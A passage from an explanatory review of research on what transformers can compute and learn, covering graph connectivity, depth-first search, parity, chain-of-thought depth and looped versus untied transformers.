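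They also prove that gradient descent can learn this second layer from search traces on a single small graph, if the vertices are renumbered at random. In a test on 300 random graphs of 16 vertices, the network eventually chose a valid next step in all 64,325 search states. But they set the first layer by hand and chose favorable starting weights for the second. Because the training and test graphs had the same number of vertices, the result doesn't explain why larger graphs are harder to learn.

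### A single graph stored in the weights

A network can also answer questions about paths without searching. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained four-layer transformers on one fixed graph at a time. The network had to predict whether a path led from one vertex to another. The prompt contained only those two vertices, so the network had to learn the graph from the answers for other pairs.

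In a two-dimensional grid whose edges all point right or up, a path exists between two vertices exactly when neither coordinate decreases from the start to the end. For example, a path leads from (1, 2) to (3, 2), but not to (3, 1). A network that has learned the coordinates needs only two comparisons to check for a path, however far apart the vertices are.

Accuracy on unseen pairs was nearly perfect on a two-dimensional grid of 100 vertices, but much lower on a five-dimensional grid of the same size. Larger networks did little better on the higher-dimensional grids, but accuracy was closer to 100% with a grid of 400 vertices.

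For ten separate chains of ten vertices, accuracy was about 80%, and larger networks did no better. This is weak, because at least two thirds of the test pairs had no path, so a network could score 67% by always answering "no". With ten chains of five vertices, accuracy was about 60%. But the networks learned ten chains of 20 or more vertices, so the number of chains alone doesn't determine whether they succeed.

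Roy and Saparov suggest that separate chains are hard because they have no simple coordinates like those of a grid. Yet two coordinates are enough for any number of chains. For the chains A→B→C and D→E→F, one can use:

A = (1, 4), B = (2, 5), C = (3, 6)

D = (4, 1), E = (5, 2), F = (6, 3)

Both coordinates rise along each chain, while any move between the chains lowers one of them, so the grid rule gives the right answer for every pair. The networks failed to learn this simple solution.

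A more likely reason, which Roy and Saparov also mention, is a shortage of examples. Ten chains of five vertices contain 100 connected pairs, 40 of which are single edges. The researchers took their 40 connected test pairs from the other 60, which left only 20 training examples of paths longer than one edge. A grid of 100 vertices has 2,925 connected pairs, while ten chains of ten vertices have 450.

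## When does training data lead to the algorithm, and when to a shortcut?

Ye and colleagues' two-layer transformers judged nearly every random 20-vertex graph correctly, but almost no graph made of two separate ten-vertex chains. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain this, since the networks were trained on a billion graphs. They also failed on graphs made of two separate ten-vertex cliques, groups in which every vertex has an edge to every other. Changing the training settings and adding layers didn't help.

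Ye and colleagues trace the failure to the hardest training graphs. Some of these contain pairs of connected vertices too far apart for the network to link by following edges. Counting edges lowers the loss on those pairs.

### How each layer triples the range

Their analysis uses a simplified network called the disentangled transformer, which has one position per vertex. The vector for vertex *i* starts as two lists of numbers. One is row *i* of the identity matrix *I*, which identifies the vertex, and the other is row *i* of the matrix *A*, which marks the vertex itself and its neighbors. Each layer then computes

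*H*ₙₑᵥᵥ = [*H*, (1/*n*) ReLU(*H W H*ᵀ) *H*]

Here *H* has one row per vertex, *W* holds the layer's weights, *n* is the number of vertices, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. The layer scores every pair of positions, adds up the vectors weighted by the scores, and appends the result to the old vector. An ordinary transformer adds the result to the old vector instead, which makes it harder to trace where a number came from. The simplified network also has no softmax, mask or feedforward step. At the end it adds up the blocks of *H*, and a positive number in row *i*, column *j* means vertices *i* and *j* are connected.

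Setting every *W* to the identity matrix is enough. The score for two positions then measures how much their lists overlap. Suppose each list covers all vertices up to distance *r*. The lists of two vertices overlap if the vertices are at most 2*r* apart, and the copied list extends *r* further, so the new list covers distances up to 3*r*. In matrix terms, *A*ᵐ*A*ᵐ*A*ᵐ = *A*³ᵐ. The lists start at distance one, so two layers reach nine and *L* layers reach 3ᴸ. Path merging only doubles the range, because each vertex copies from a vertex already in its own set. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same tripling for each loop of a looped transformer.

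A path of five vertices, 1–2–3–4–5, is slightly too long for one layer. Vertex 1 has the list {1, 2}, vertex 2 has {1, 2, 3}, and vertex 3 has {2, 3, 4}. Vertex 1 shares two entries with vertex 2, one with vertex 3, and none with vertices 4 and 5. Its score with itself is three, with two from shared entries and one from the match in the identity matrix.

| Vertex | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
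| Attention score with vertex 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Final score for a connection to vertex 1 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Vertex 1 finds vertex 4, which is three steps away, by copying vertex 3's list. None of the lists it copies contains vertex 5, so the network wrongly treats vertices 1 and 5 as unconnected.

Ye and colleagues prove that no other choice of nonnegative weights extends this range, because the network always gets some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1 wrong. If it ever gives a positive score to two vertices in separate parts of a graph, later layers can't cancel the mistake without negative weights. The mistake depends on the edges among at most 4 × 3ᴸ⁻¹ vertices, so it also occurs in a graph that keeps those edges and adds a separate path of 3ᴸ + 1 edges. If the network never makes this mistake, information about a vertex travels at most 3ᴸ steps, so the two ends of a path with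 3ᴸ + 1 edges get a score of zero although they are connected.

For two layers, the proof needs 23 vertices, 12 for the mistake and 11 for the path, so it doesn't quite cover the 20-vertex graphs in the original experiment.

### Following paths and counting edges

Renumbering the vertices of a graph doesn't change which of them are connected, so Ye and colleagues studied networks in which every layer treats all vertices alike. They found that training leads close to this symmetry even when nothing enforces it. Renumbering can move any diagonal entry of a matrix to any other diagonal position, and any off-diagonal entry to any other off-diagonal position. Under this symmetry, each *n* × *n* block of *W* must therefore have one value along its diagonal and one value everywhere else, so it equals *aI* + *bJ*, where *J* is a matrix of ones.

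In a one-layer network, the block that compares lists of neighbors gives vertices *i* and *k* the score

*a* (*A*²)ᵢₖ + *b* *d*ᵢ*d*ₖ

where (*A*²)ᵢₖ is the number of vertices that appear in both lists, and *d*ᵢ is the number of edges at vertex *i*, plus one. The part with *a* follows paths. The part with *b* counts edges and ignores where they lead. In two separate cliques of ten vertices, *d* is ten everywhere, so the edge-counting part gives two vertices in different cliques the same score as two in the same clique.

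On the path of five vertices, edge counting corrects the network's mistake. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the final score for vertices 1 and 5 rises from zero to 0.28. But removing the edge between vertices 3 and 4 disconnects vertices 1 and 5, and their score is still 0.24.

| Graph | Are 1 and 5 connected? | Score from following paths | Score from counting edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2–3–4–5 | Yes | 0 | 0.28 |
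| 1–2–3 and 4–5 | No | 0 | 0.24 |

Training on the whole path increases *b* and training on the broken path decreases it, so its final value depends on how often each kind of graph occurs in the training data.

### Two phases of training

To work out this balance, Ye and colleagues turn each score *z* into a probability that the pair is connected, *p* = 1 − *e*^(−*αz*), with a constant *α* > 0, and use the cross-entropy loss. Let *D* be the rate at which a pair's score rises as *b* increases. The loss then changes with *b* at the rate

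*α* × average of [ sum of *D* over unconnected pairs − sum of *D*(1 − *p*)/*p* over connected pairs ]

Training lowers *b* when this quantity is positive and raises *b* when it is negative. The factor (1 − *p*)/*p* shrinks sharply as the network's predictions improve, from 99 for a connected pair given a probability of 1% to about 0.01 for one given 99%. If *D* is the same for all pairs, one connected pair at 1% outweighs 98 unconnected pairs.

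At the start of training, the network gives low probabilities even to neighbors, so the sum over connected pairs is large and both parts of the weights grow. In a one-layer network trained on graphs of eight vertices, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps.

By then the path-following part has learned to join nearby vertices, so those pairs have little effect on further training. The connected pairs that still affect it are mostly those more than 3ᴸ steps apart. The path-following part gives these pairs a score of zero however long training lasts, so only edge counting can raise their score. The edge-counting part survives if there are many such pairs, but if there are few, the unconnected pairs drive it toward zero.

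The training data must therefore include unconnected pairs as well as graphs within the network's range. If every training graph were connected, a network that always answered "yes" would make no errors, so training would not reduce *b*.

Ye and colleagues also prove how individual graphs change *b* in a network that has no edge-counting part yet. A connected graph with a diameter above 3ᴸ increases *b*. A disconnected graph within range decreases it, provided that its unconnected pairs outweigh its connected ones in the formula. But hardly any graph in the original experiment was connected. Each possible edge was present with a probability of 8%, so an average graph had about four vertices with no edges. Edge counting probably persisted because of pairs of distant vertices within the largest cluster of a disconnected graph. The formula covers these pairs, but the theorem about connected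 graphs does not.

The main theorem is also conditional. Wherever training settles, *b* must be zero if the sum over unconnected pairs is the larger one there. The theorem doesn't establish which training sets meet this condition, so it gives no maximum share of too-hard graphs.

A rough calculation suggests what happens as that share grows. Take all the pairs that the path-following part scores at zero, and suppose that *b* raises their scores equally. If a fraction *f* of them are connected, the two sums balance when

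1 − *f* = *f* (1 − *p*)/*p*

which gives *p* = *f*. The network ends up predicting the base rate. If 5% of these pairs are connected, it gives each of them a probability of 5%, which still amounts to a "no". If 60% are connected, it gives them all 60% and so joins separate clusters. Real edge counting is more selective, since it gives higher scores to vertices with more edges.

### Changing the training graphs

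Experimental results agreed well with the predicted range. Ye and colleagues trained simplified networks with two layers on graphs of 24 vertices, and with three layers on graphs of 64. The two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate for connected pairs up to nine steps apart, and the three-layer networks for pairs up to 27 steps apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. A standard two-layer transformer also reached its limit at nine steps. The test considers only connected pairs, so it wouldn't detect false connections between separate clusters.

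In the more important test, Ye and colleagues removed the graphs that were too hard. They repeated the original experiment with the same kind of two-layer standard transformer, but kept only random graphs with a diameter of at most nine. The network now succeeded on the two ten-vertex chains and did better on the two cliques. In the one-layer simplified network, the same kind of filter raised the path-following part's share of the weights, measured by their squared size, to nearly 100%.

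Removing too many graphs also did harm. A one-layer network has a range of three, and its results on pairs of chains depended on the largest diameter in its training data:

| Largest diameter in training | Chains of length two | Chains of length three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Succeeded | Failed |
| 3 | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| 4 | Struggled | Struggled |

The network trained on graphs with diameters of up to two could have handled paths of length three, but its training never required it to. So the best training set included graphs at the limit of what the network could handle and none beyond it. The outcome also depended on the graphs' density. With diameters of up to three, the network learned to follow paths when each possible edge was included with a probability between about 0.1 and 0.32.

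Including a few graphs that were too hard did not hurt accuracy on the chains. When Ye and colleagues mixed such graphs back into the training data, the network remained perfect on the chains as long as the path-following part made up more than about 90% of the weights. This fits the rough calculation, in which a small share of distant pairs leads only to small scores. The network trained on diameters of up to four probably struggled because graphs of diameter four made up too much of its data.

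The failure of deeper networks is harder to explain. A three-layer network has a range of 27, and its 20-vertex training graphs could have diameters of at most 19, so all of them were within range. By the argument about distant pairs, it should have learned to follow paths. Ye and colleagues suggest that networks need training graphs at the limit of their range, which this dataset did not contain. But the one-layer network trained on diameters of up to two still handled chains of length two. Some random graphs of 20 vertices have diameter nine, so by analogy a deeper network should have handled chains of that diameter, though such graphs may have been too rare in training.

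### How far the result extends

The proofs assume non-negative weights, simplified attention, layers that treat all vertices alike, and random graphs in which every edge is equally likely. The predictions still held in the experiments, where Ye and colleagues didn't force the weights to be non-negative or symmetric. Ma and Sojoudi also use the symmetry between vertices to prove that training can produce depth-first search, so at least this assumption is useful for other graph tasks.

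Even the standard transformers in these experiments differ from language models. They have feedforward steps and layer normalization, but they use ReLU instead of softmax and have no mask. Each position also receives a full row of *A*, while a language model would have to gather a vertex's neighbors from a list of edges.

The networks also had an easier training signal than many other networks do. They had to label every pair of vertices, so a graph with two vertices nine steps apart also supplied easier examples, the pairs at every shorter distance. Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-graph task had no easier examples, so removing hard ones would not have made it learnable.

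Training can also produce a shortcut when every example is within range. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song et al., 2025) studies a task that needs only one lookup. A trigger word occurs twice in a sequence, and the network must repeat the word that followed it the first time. In each training sequence, the same number of filler words comes before each occurrence, so the network can either match the trigger, as an induction head does, or copy the word in the middle of the sequence. Both methods get every training example right, but only matching works when the two stretches of filler differ in length.

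The variety of lengths determines which method the network learns. Only sequences with ten filler words strengthen the positional rule for ℓ = 10, while sequences of every length strengthen matching. Kawata and colleagues measure this with the ratio

*R* = (largest *q*ℓ/ℓ) / (sum of *q*ℓ/ℓ over all lengths)

where *q*ℓ is the share of training sequences with filler length ℓ. If ℓ is always 10, *R* is 1. If ℓ is spread evenly from 10 to 19, *R* is about 0.14. They prove that the network learns matching when *R* is below a threshold, and that the threshold falls in proportion to the number of possible trigger words. Each trigger has to be matched separately, so with more triggers the signal for matching is spread more thinly. The proof covers a single-layer network after one large gradient step on each of its two weight matrices.

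For connectivity, deciding which examples to remove is easy, because the diameter measures a graph's difficulty and 3ᴸ gives the network's range. A rougher result, such as one showing only that depth proportional to log *n* is enough, wouldn't show where to set the cutoff. For questions in ordinary language, nobody has a comparable measure of difficulty or range, so researchers can't yet apply the method to them directly.

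Training on easy examples can be enough for a network to learn the algorithm if it writes out its steps. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) give a one-layer network the edges of two separate chains and a starting vertex, and ask for the last vertex of that chain. The network can write other vertices before it answers, and reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer. They prove that if enough training examples start near the end of a chain, a simplified network learns to move along the chain one vertex at a time, and that this also works from starting points further away than any in training. If such examples are too rare, learning is infeasible for long chains. The network applies the same rule at every written step, so a longer chain only takes more repetitions. The one-layer network of Ye and colleagues had to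 cover the whole distance in a single forward pass, and after training on graphs with diameters of up to two, it failed on graphs of diameter three.

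## What does writing out the steps change?

A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer. The number of layers limits the serial depth of a single forward pass, but each token the model writes becomes input to another pass, so writing more tokens allows more serial depth. A 96-layer network that writes 100 tokens and then a one-token answer runs up to 101 × 96 = 9,696 layers in sequence.

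A longer prompt doesn't have this effect. Layer 10 can read what layer 9 computed at any earlier position, but layer 96's results can reach layer 1 only through the written token. That token is selected from the last layer's output and enters the first layer at the next position. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries only about 17 bits, but that is plenty for the 16-node puzzle from the first section. A two-layer transformer could write 12, 0, 9, 14, 3, 7, 10, 1, with only one lookup per pass.

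### How many steps are enough?

What a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the input length *n*:

| Tokens written | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About *n* | State tracking for any machine with a fixed number of states, including the five objects |
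| About *n*² | Directed graph connectivity, among others |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

The last three rows come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), which shows that a transformer can imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing *t* tokens. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved along its tape. To determine what the current cell contains, the network has to find when the machine last visited that cell.

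Attention can average the moves so far, which gives the machine's position divided by the number of moves. The network therefore represents cell 3 as the pair (3/6, 1/6) after six moves and (3/10, 1/10) after ten. Both pairs point in the same direction, so layer normalization turns them into the same vector, and a query for cell 3 matches both. The construction assumes idealized attention, which splits its weight equally among the best matches, and a slightly modified form of layer normalization. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical.

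*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how a transformer can simulate a circuit instead. Each written token is the output of one gate. The position encoding specifies the next gate and its two inputs, attention fetches those inputs, and the feedforward step computes the gate's output. A circuit with *T* gates takes about *T* tokens, however deep it is. Because the position encoding contains the circuit's wiring, each input length needs its own network, while Merrill and Sabharwal's construction works for every length.

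Li and colleagues also explain why log *n* steps add so little. If the model writes log₂ *n* bits, only *n* different texts are possible. An input of 1,024 tokens, for example, allows 1,024 texts of ten bits each. A circuit can contain a copy of the transformer for every possible text. Each copy checks all ten bits at once to see whether the transformer would have written them, and the circuit outputs the answer from the copy that passes. This makes the circuit larger but only slightly deeper.

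Writing out steps also adds training labels, so better results may not come from the extra depth. To separate the effects of labels and depth, Li and colleagues trained transformers to compose rearrangements of five objects. Some networks had to output the running results at the input positions, where they couldn't read them back. Their accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing one number out of five. Networks that wrote the same results and could read them back did well even with few layers, so the labels alone were not enough for shallow networks. Since then, 24-layer networks trained with a curriculum have tracked about 300 rearrangements without writing out any steps.

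### Many short chains, and filler tokens

A model can also use extra computation to write many short chains in parallel and take a majority vote. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares this with writing one long chain. The task gives a graph made of two separate, identical parts and asks which of two vertices is connected to a starting vertex. One chain of polynomial length can solve it. But a vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than a coin flip, assuming that TC0 does not contain all of L. Because the chains run in parallel and a threshold gate can count the votes, the whole procedure fits in a circuit of constant depth.

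In a simpler model for studying longer chains, each written step looks up the neighbors of one vertex. If each part of the graph is a path of *L* edges, *L* − 1 lookups are enough. With (*L* − 2)/2 or fewer lookups, accuracy is exactly 50%, so adding more votes doesn't help.

The exponential gap appears in graphs with a row of *d* junctions, where two routes lead from each junction to the next and one is twice as long as the other. A chain that picks routes at random and has room for only 1.2 times the length of the shortest path must take the short route at least 80% of the time to reach the end. With ten junctions, about 5.5% of such chains succeed, but with 50 junctions only about one in 84,000 does. The rest can only guess the answer, so a vote among the chains is decided mostly by guesses. A single chain with room for twice the length of the shortest path always reaches the end.

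Mirtaheri and colleagues found the same trade-off in a small transformer trained on the task and in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model. In some settings, when chains were slightly shorter, many more were needed to compensate. Their one-vertex rule is a simplification that suits shallow networks better than deep ones, which can follow many edges in one pass.

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, also add only parallel work. The dots don't depend on what the network has computed, so a user could put them in the prompt and the network would process them all in one forward pass. The same is true of any words that a model would write regardless of its intermediate results. A fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many filler tokens therefore stays within TC0, while one that generates polynomially many tokens based on its intermediate results can solve every problem in P.

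Li and colleagues use this to explain an earlier experiment in which a language model wrote only dots before its answer and did no better than when it answered directly. The result is weak evidence for the theory, because a model may need training on rows of dots before it can use them. Filler tokens can still help when a problem needs more parallel computation than the prompt's tokens allow, as in the connectivity construction with one blank token for every triple of vertices.

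### Learning parity with a trace

For parity, writing out the steps helps during training. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can represent the parity of a hidden set of bits without them. In one of the paper's examples, the input is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the hidden bits are the first, second and fourth. Without written steps, the training sequence gives only the answer, 0, after the input, whereas with them it gives the running parity after each hidden bit, which is 0, 1, 0.

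No single input bit provides any information about the final answer. But once the previous total is known, the next total depends on one input bit and is uncorrelated with the others. The learner can therefore find the hidden bits one at a time. For ten hidden bits out of 30, it has to consider about 10 × 30 = 300 possibilities instead of 30 million sets.

In the proof, this correlation first appears in the feedforward weights. It then leads attention to focus on the right bit, after which the feedforward step learns to combine that bit with the previous total. Wen and colleagues show that with traces, the number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than the length of the input, while without traces it grows exponentially with the number of hidden bits. The proof of exponential growth applies to networks that are small relative to the problem and pass over the data a constant number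 of times. But in their experiments with ordinary four-layer transformers on 30 bits, the number of examples also grew exponentially without traces and linearly with them.

In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) arrange the steps as a tree. For eight hidden bits, the network computes the parity of four pairs, then combines the results in pairs until one is left. If the training input always contains the correct earlier results, a simplified one-layer transformer can learn the task in one large gradient step. The number of examples it needs grows slightly faster than the square of the input length.

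Their experiments also tested whether serial depth is enough without labels for the steps. With 32 hidden bits out of 64, one network applied its layer 31 times in a row but had a label only for the final answer. It had enough depth, but its loss stayed at the level of a network that always outputs zero. Another network had labels for every step but had to build on its own earlier outputs during training. Its loss on the steps fell, but its final answers never improved, because an early mistake ruins the later steps. Training succeeded when the network received the correct earlier results, or when a filter switched off the later steps until the earlier ones worked.

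### Learning to search a graph

Unlike parity, graph search requires decisions along the way. In experiments by Saparov and colleagues, training still got harder as graphs grew, even when the transformer wrote out its steps. Ma and Sojoudi prove results about how large a transformer must be to write out a depth-first search, and how quickly it can learn the method in training. They also provide proofs of all their theoretical results in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

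A layer's size here is the number of heads times the width times the number of bits per number, which is roughly how much information the layer can deliver to one position. For a graph with *N* vertices, a one-layer transformer needs a size of order *N*². The prompt lists each edge as two tokens, a source and a target, and a single layer cannot combine them before the last position has to use them.

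The proof reduces this to a communication problem. Alice has *M* secret bits and encodes each in the target of a different edge. Bob chooses which edge starts at the current vertex. Alice's tokens don't depend on his choice, so he can receive only a fixed summary of them through attention. He must be able to recover any of the *M* bits from that summary, so it needs about *M* bits, and the number of edges in a dense graph is proportional to *N*².

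With two layers, a size of order *N* log *N* is enough, because the first layer can copy each edge's source to its target. For 1,000 vertices, ignoring constant factors, that is about 10,000 instead of a million. The total number of weights doesn't shrink in the same way, since the weight matrices have about *N*² entries in both cases.

The second layer's forward head and its weaker backtracking head both use the written trace as memory. The forward head adds a score for every neighbor of the current vertex and subtracts one for every vertex already in the trace. The backtracking head compares the arrivals and departures at the current vertex. Completed trips to a neighbor and back cancel out, leaving only the vertex the search first came from.

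The look-ahead of 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps for *k* layers, mentioned earlier, comes from the network's middle layers. The first layer joins the ends of each edge, the second collects neighbors, and the last chooses a move. Each of the *k* − 3 layers in between doubles the distance. This part of the construction uses attention without a mask.

Ma and Sojoudi chose the single graph in their training data carefully. In their 16-vertex experiment, a short path leads to a vertex with eight dead ends. The trace visits each dead end, returning to that vertex each time, and then backs out, which takes 18 steps. As the training time *t* grows, the forward head's strength grows like 2 log *t* and the backtracking head's like log *t*, so moving to an unvisited neighbor outweighs backtracking by a growing margin.

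They prove that the loss falls toward zero on every directed graph with *N* vertices, at least as fast as

*t*^(−(*N* − 1)/*N*)

up to a constant. The slowest case is a return to the root, which never occurs in the training trace. For 16 vertices the predicted exponent is −0.9375, and the experiment matched it. The result depends on the choice of starting weights, however. If they are all equal, the backtracking head may never become active.

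### Steps that nobody supplies

In these proofs, the network learns to imitate correct steps written for it. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so the model has to produce useful steps itself. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) shows that, even for very simple models, feedback on only the final answer can leave a computational obstacle that feedback on the steps removes.

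Sometimes the right steps are in the training data but rare. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to compute the parity of 50 bits (*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*). A quarter of the examples included the running totals, and the rest gave only the answer. After millions of examples, the networks had learned to write correct running totals about a quarter of the time and to guess the answer otherwise. When they always chose the most likely next token, they left out the running totals and were right only half the time.

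Reinforcement learning fixed this almost at once, because answers with a trace were always right and those without one were right only half the time. If each round retrains the network on its own correct answers, the odds of writing a trace double each time, from 1:3 to 2:3, then 4:3, then 8:3. Even if only 1% of examples had traces, seven rounds would make them the more common response. The answers grew from one token to 50 during training because traces became more common. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the method works in a simplified setting unless traces are exponentially rare. Reinforcement learning here only made the network use steps it had already learned by imitation.

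Finding steps that are not in the data is harder. In the two-chain task of Ran-Milo and colleagues, the model initially has a slight preference for moving forward and sometimes jumps to the other chain, after which it's equally likely to finish on either chain. If it starts near the end, a forward step often leads to a reward before any jump happens. If it starts far away, it almost always jumps before reaching the end, so no single step has much effect on the reward. When every training example starts far from the end, the model's behavior barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

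Ran-Milo and colleagues saw a similar effect in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on puzzles made of linked equations. After training only on problems of difficulty 15, it solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. Training on a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%, and a mixture from 1 to 10 raised it to 91.6%. Training only on very easy problems also failed.

The spacing between difficulty levels also matters. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies state tracking with a one-layer transformer that already performs each single update perfectly and only has to learn which update comes next. When rewarded only for final answers, the model learns short sequences, but beyond a certain length the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small. Training on supervised traces avoids this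 problem. So does training on a mixture of lengths if each is at most a constant factor longer than the one before, because the model is still learning from one length when the next starts to give a useful signal. Large gaps between lengths cause long plateaus followed by sudden jumps. Huang and colleagues saw the same contrast when training on multiplication problems with a mixture of digit lengths.

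This may be why reinforcement learning often makes models more reliable without extending the range of problems they can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model gets no reward on the problems that most require new ways of reasoning, because it never solves them.

Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't guarantee that its written steps produce those answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found tasks where, even after training, the written reasoning had little influence on the answer. On those tasks, training without written reasoning improved accuracy by a similar amount. A long chain of thought therefore isn't evidence that a model used the serial depth available to it.

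### Written steps or more layers?

Adding layers can provide the same serial depth in far fewer sequential steps. A shallow transformer can track 1,000 rearrangements of five objects by writing 1,000 intermediate results, while the doubling construction from the section on realistic input sizes needs 45 layers and no writing. Layers can still save steps when doubling is impossible, because each layer can process many positions at once. For a circuit with 50 levels of 100 gates each, Li and colleagues' construction takes about 5,000 tokens, whereas the number of layers needed is roughly proportional to the 50 levels.

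*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes a general version of this advantage. A looped transformer can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of steps. With only about log *n* steps, the looped transformer can do strictly more under the usual conjectures, because it can decide graph connectivity while a chain of thought of that length can only solve problems in TC0.

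Writing out steps and adding layers both take more computation. Writing 1,000 tokens takes about as much arithmetic as reading 1,000 more tokens of prompt, but the model has to produce them one after another. Each new token also attends to all the earlier ones, so the total computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length. Extra layers add computation for every token, including the easy ones. An ordinary transformer also uses the same number of layers for every problem, while a chain of thought can be longer for harder problems.

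Layers are also harder to train without labels for the steps, but a model may need written steps only during training. Ma and Sojoudi describe a 2026 proof that a transformer with log₂ *k* layers can learn the parity of *k* hidden bits this way. Training starts with all the steps written out and removes them in log₂ *k* stages. The trained network computes the answer without writing any steps, and training still needs only polynomially many examples.

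## Why do looped transformers learn iterations that ordinary ones miss?

A looped transformer that runs a block of four layers eight times performs 32 layer evaluations in a row, so it has the same effective depth as an ordinary 32-layer transformer. An ordinary transformer is "untied", meaning its layers don't share weights.

Sesodia and colleagues trace the design to the Universal Transformer, which Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues introduced in 2018. It could also learn when to stop looping. In 2023, Angeliki Giannou and colleagues showed that even a shallow transformer can act as a programmable computer if it runs in a loop. A year later, Liu Yang and colleagues trained looped transformers to fit models, such as straight lines and decision trees, to data in the prompt. Looping helped the networks imitate learning algorithms such as gradient descent.

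An untied network can express everything that a looped network of the same width and effective depth can. Copying the weights of the looped network's shared block into every group of layers in the untied network makes the two compute the same function. The untied network can also express many other functions, because its layers are free to differ. Any advantage of looping at equal depth must therefore come from training.

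### Following a cycle

Sesodia and colleagues compared the two designs on the 16-node puzzle from the first section, with questions of up to 15 hops. Training covered only single hops for the first 7,000 of 100,000 steps, then gradually added longer questions until step 30,000. A run counted as successful if the network ended with at least 80% accuracy at every number of hops.

The looped network had four layers, eight loops and 3.2 million parameters. The untied network had 32 layers and 25.7 million parameters.

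| Learning rate | Successful runs, looped | Successful runs, untied |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The untied network probably wouldn't have succeeded at the highest learning rate even with more training, because its loss barely changed after step 30,000. But at its best learning rate it succeeded almost as often as the looped network, and a difference of one run in five could easily be chance. The clearest advantage of looping here is that it works over a wider range of learning rates. The looped network was also slightly faster at a learning rate of 0.0003, finding solutions after 45,000 steps on average instead of 55,000.

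Both the effective depth and the number of loops mattered. At a rate of 0.001, no network with an effective depth of eight or less succeeded. At a depth of 32, eight layers looped four times always succeeded, but 16 layers looped twice never did. At a depth of 16, networks with four or eight loops succeeded in two of five runs, and those with two loops or none always failed.

The researchers also got two of the five untied runs at 0.001 to succeed by adding outputs after layers 8, 16 and 24 and including their errors in the loss. These outputs gave the early layers a more direct training signal, but they had the same targets as the final output, so the network still received no labels for the nodes along the way.

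Neither design did well on cycles of 32 nodes, where 15 hops take 15 steps because there is no shorter route. With a learning rate of 0.0003, the untied network learned only single hops in all three runs. The looped network learned up to six hops in one run, one hop in another and none in the third, so the evidence for its advantage on longer chains comes from a single run.

### What happens in each loop

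To see how the networks solved the task, Sesodia and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular node from a network's internal vectors. They applied the probes after every layer, at the position just before the answer. A node counted as readable if its probe was at least 50 percentage points more accurate than a control probe trained on shuffled labels. The table gives the first layer at which each node became readable on four-hop questions, in one run of each kind.

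| Network | Learning rate | First node | Second node | Third node | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped | 0.0003 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Untied | 0.0003 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, with extra outputs | 0.001 | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |
| Untied (failed run) | 0.001 | 27 | Never | Never | Never |

The nodes appeared one after another in the looped network, roughly one per loop, but close together in the late layers of the untied network that solved the task. The untied network's first 25 layers may still have done useful work, because the probes read only one position, and a method like pointer doubling does much of its computation at the positions of the arrows.

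The looped networks adapted to the number of loops they had. On eight-hop questions, a network with 16 loops usually took about one hop per loop and finished by the twelfth, while a network with four loops fitted several hops into each. One 16-loop run was an exception, answering 99% of eight-hop questions correctly although the probes never found the second to seventh nodes.

Even if a node can be read from the network's vectors, the network might not use it to produce the answer. To test this, the researchers ran the looped network on two questions about the same cycle with different starting nodes. Partway through the first run, they swapped in vectors from the second run at two positions, the one before the answer and the answer's first digit. In two of three networks, a swap after the second loop or later always produced the second question's answer. In the third, this was true only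 from the sixth loop on.

The swapped vectors determine the answer, but they might contain more than the current node. A stricter test used two different cycles. If the vectors held only the current node, the network should have continued from that node along the first cycle's arrows. Only one of five networks did this more often than chance, and it did so just 19% of the time. The evidence that looped networks pass through the nodes in order is therefore stronger than the evidence that each loop applies one reusable step.

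### Facts in the wrong layers

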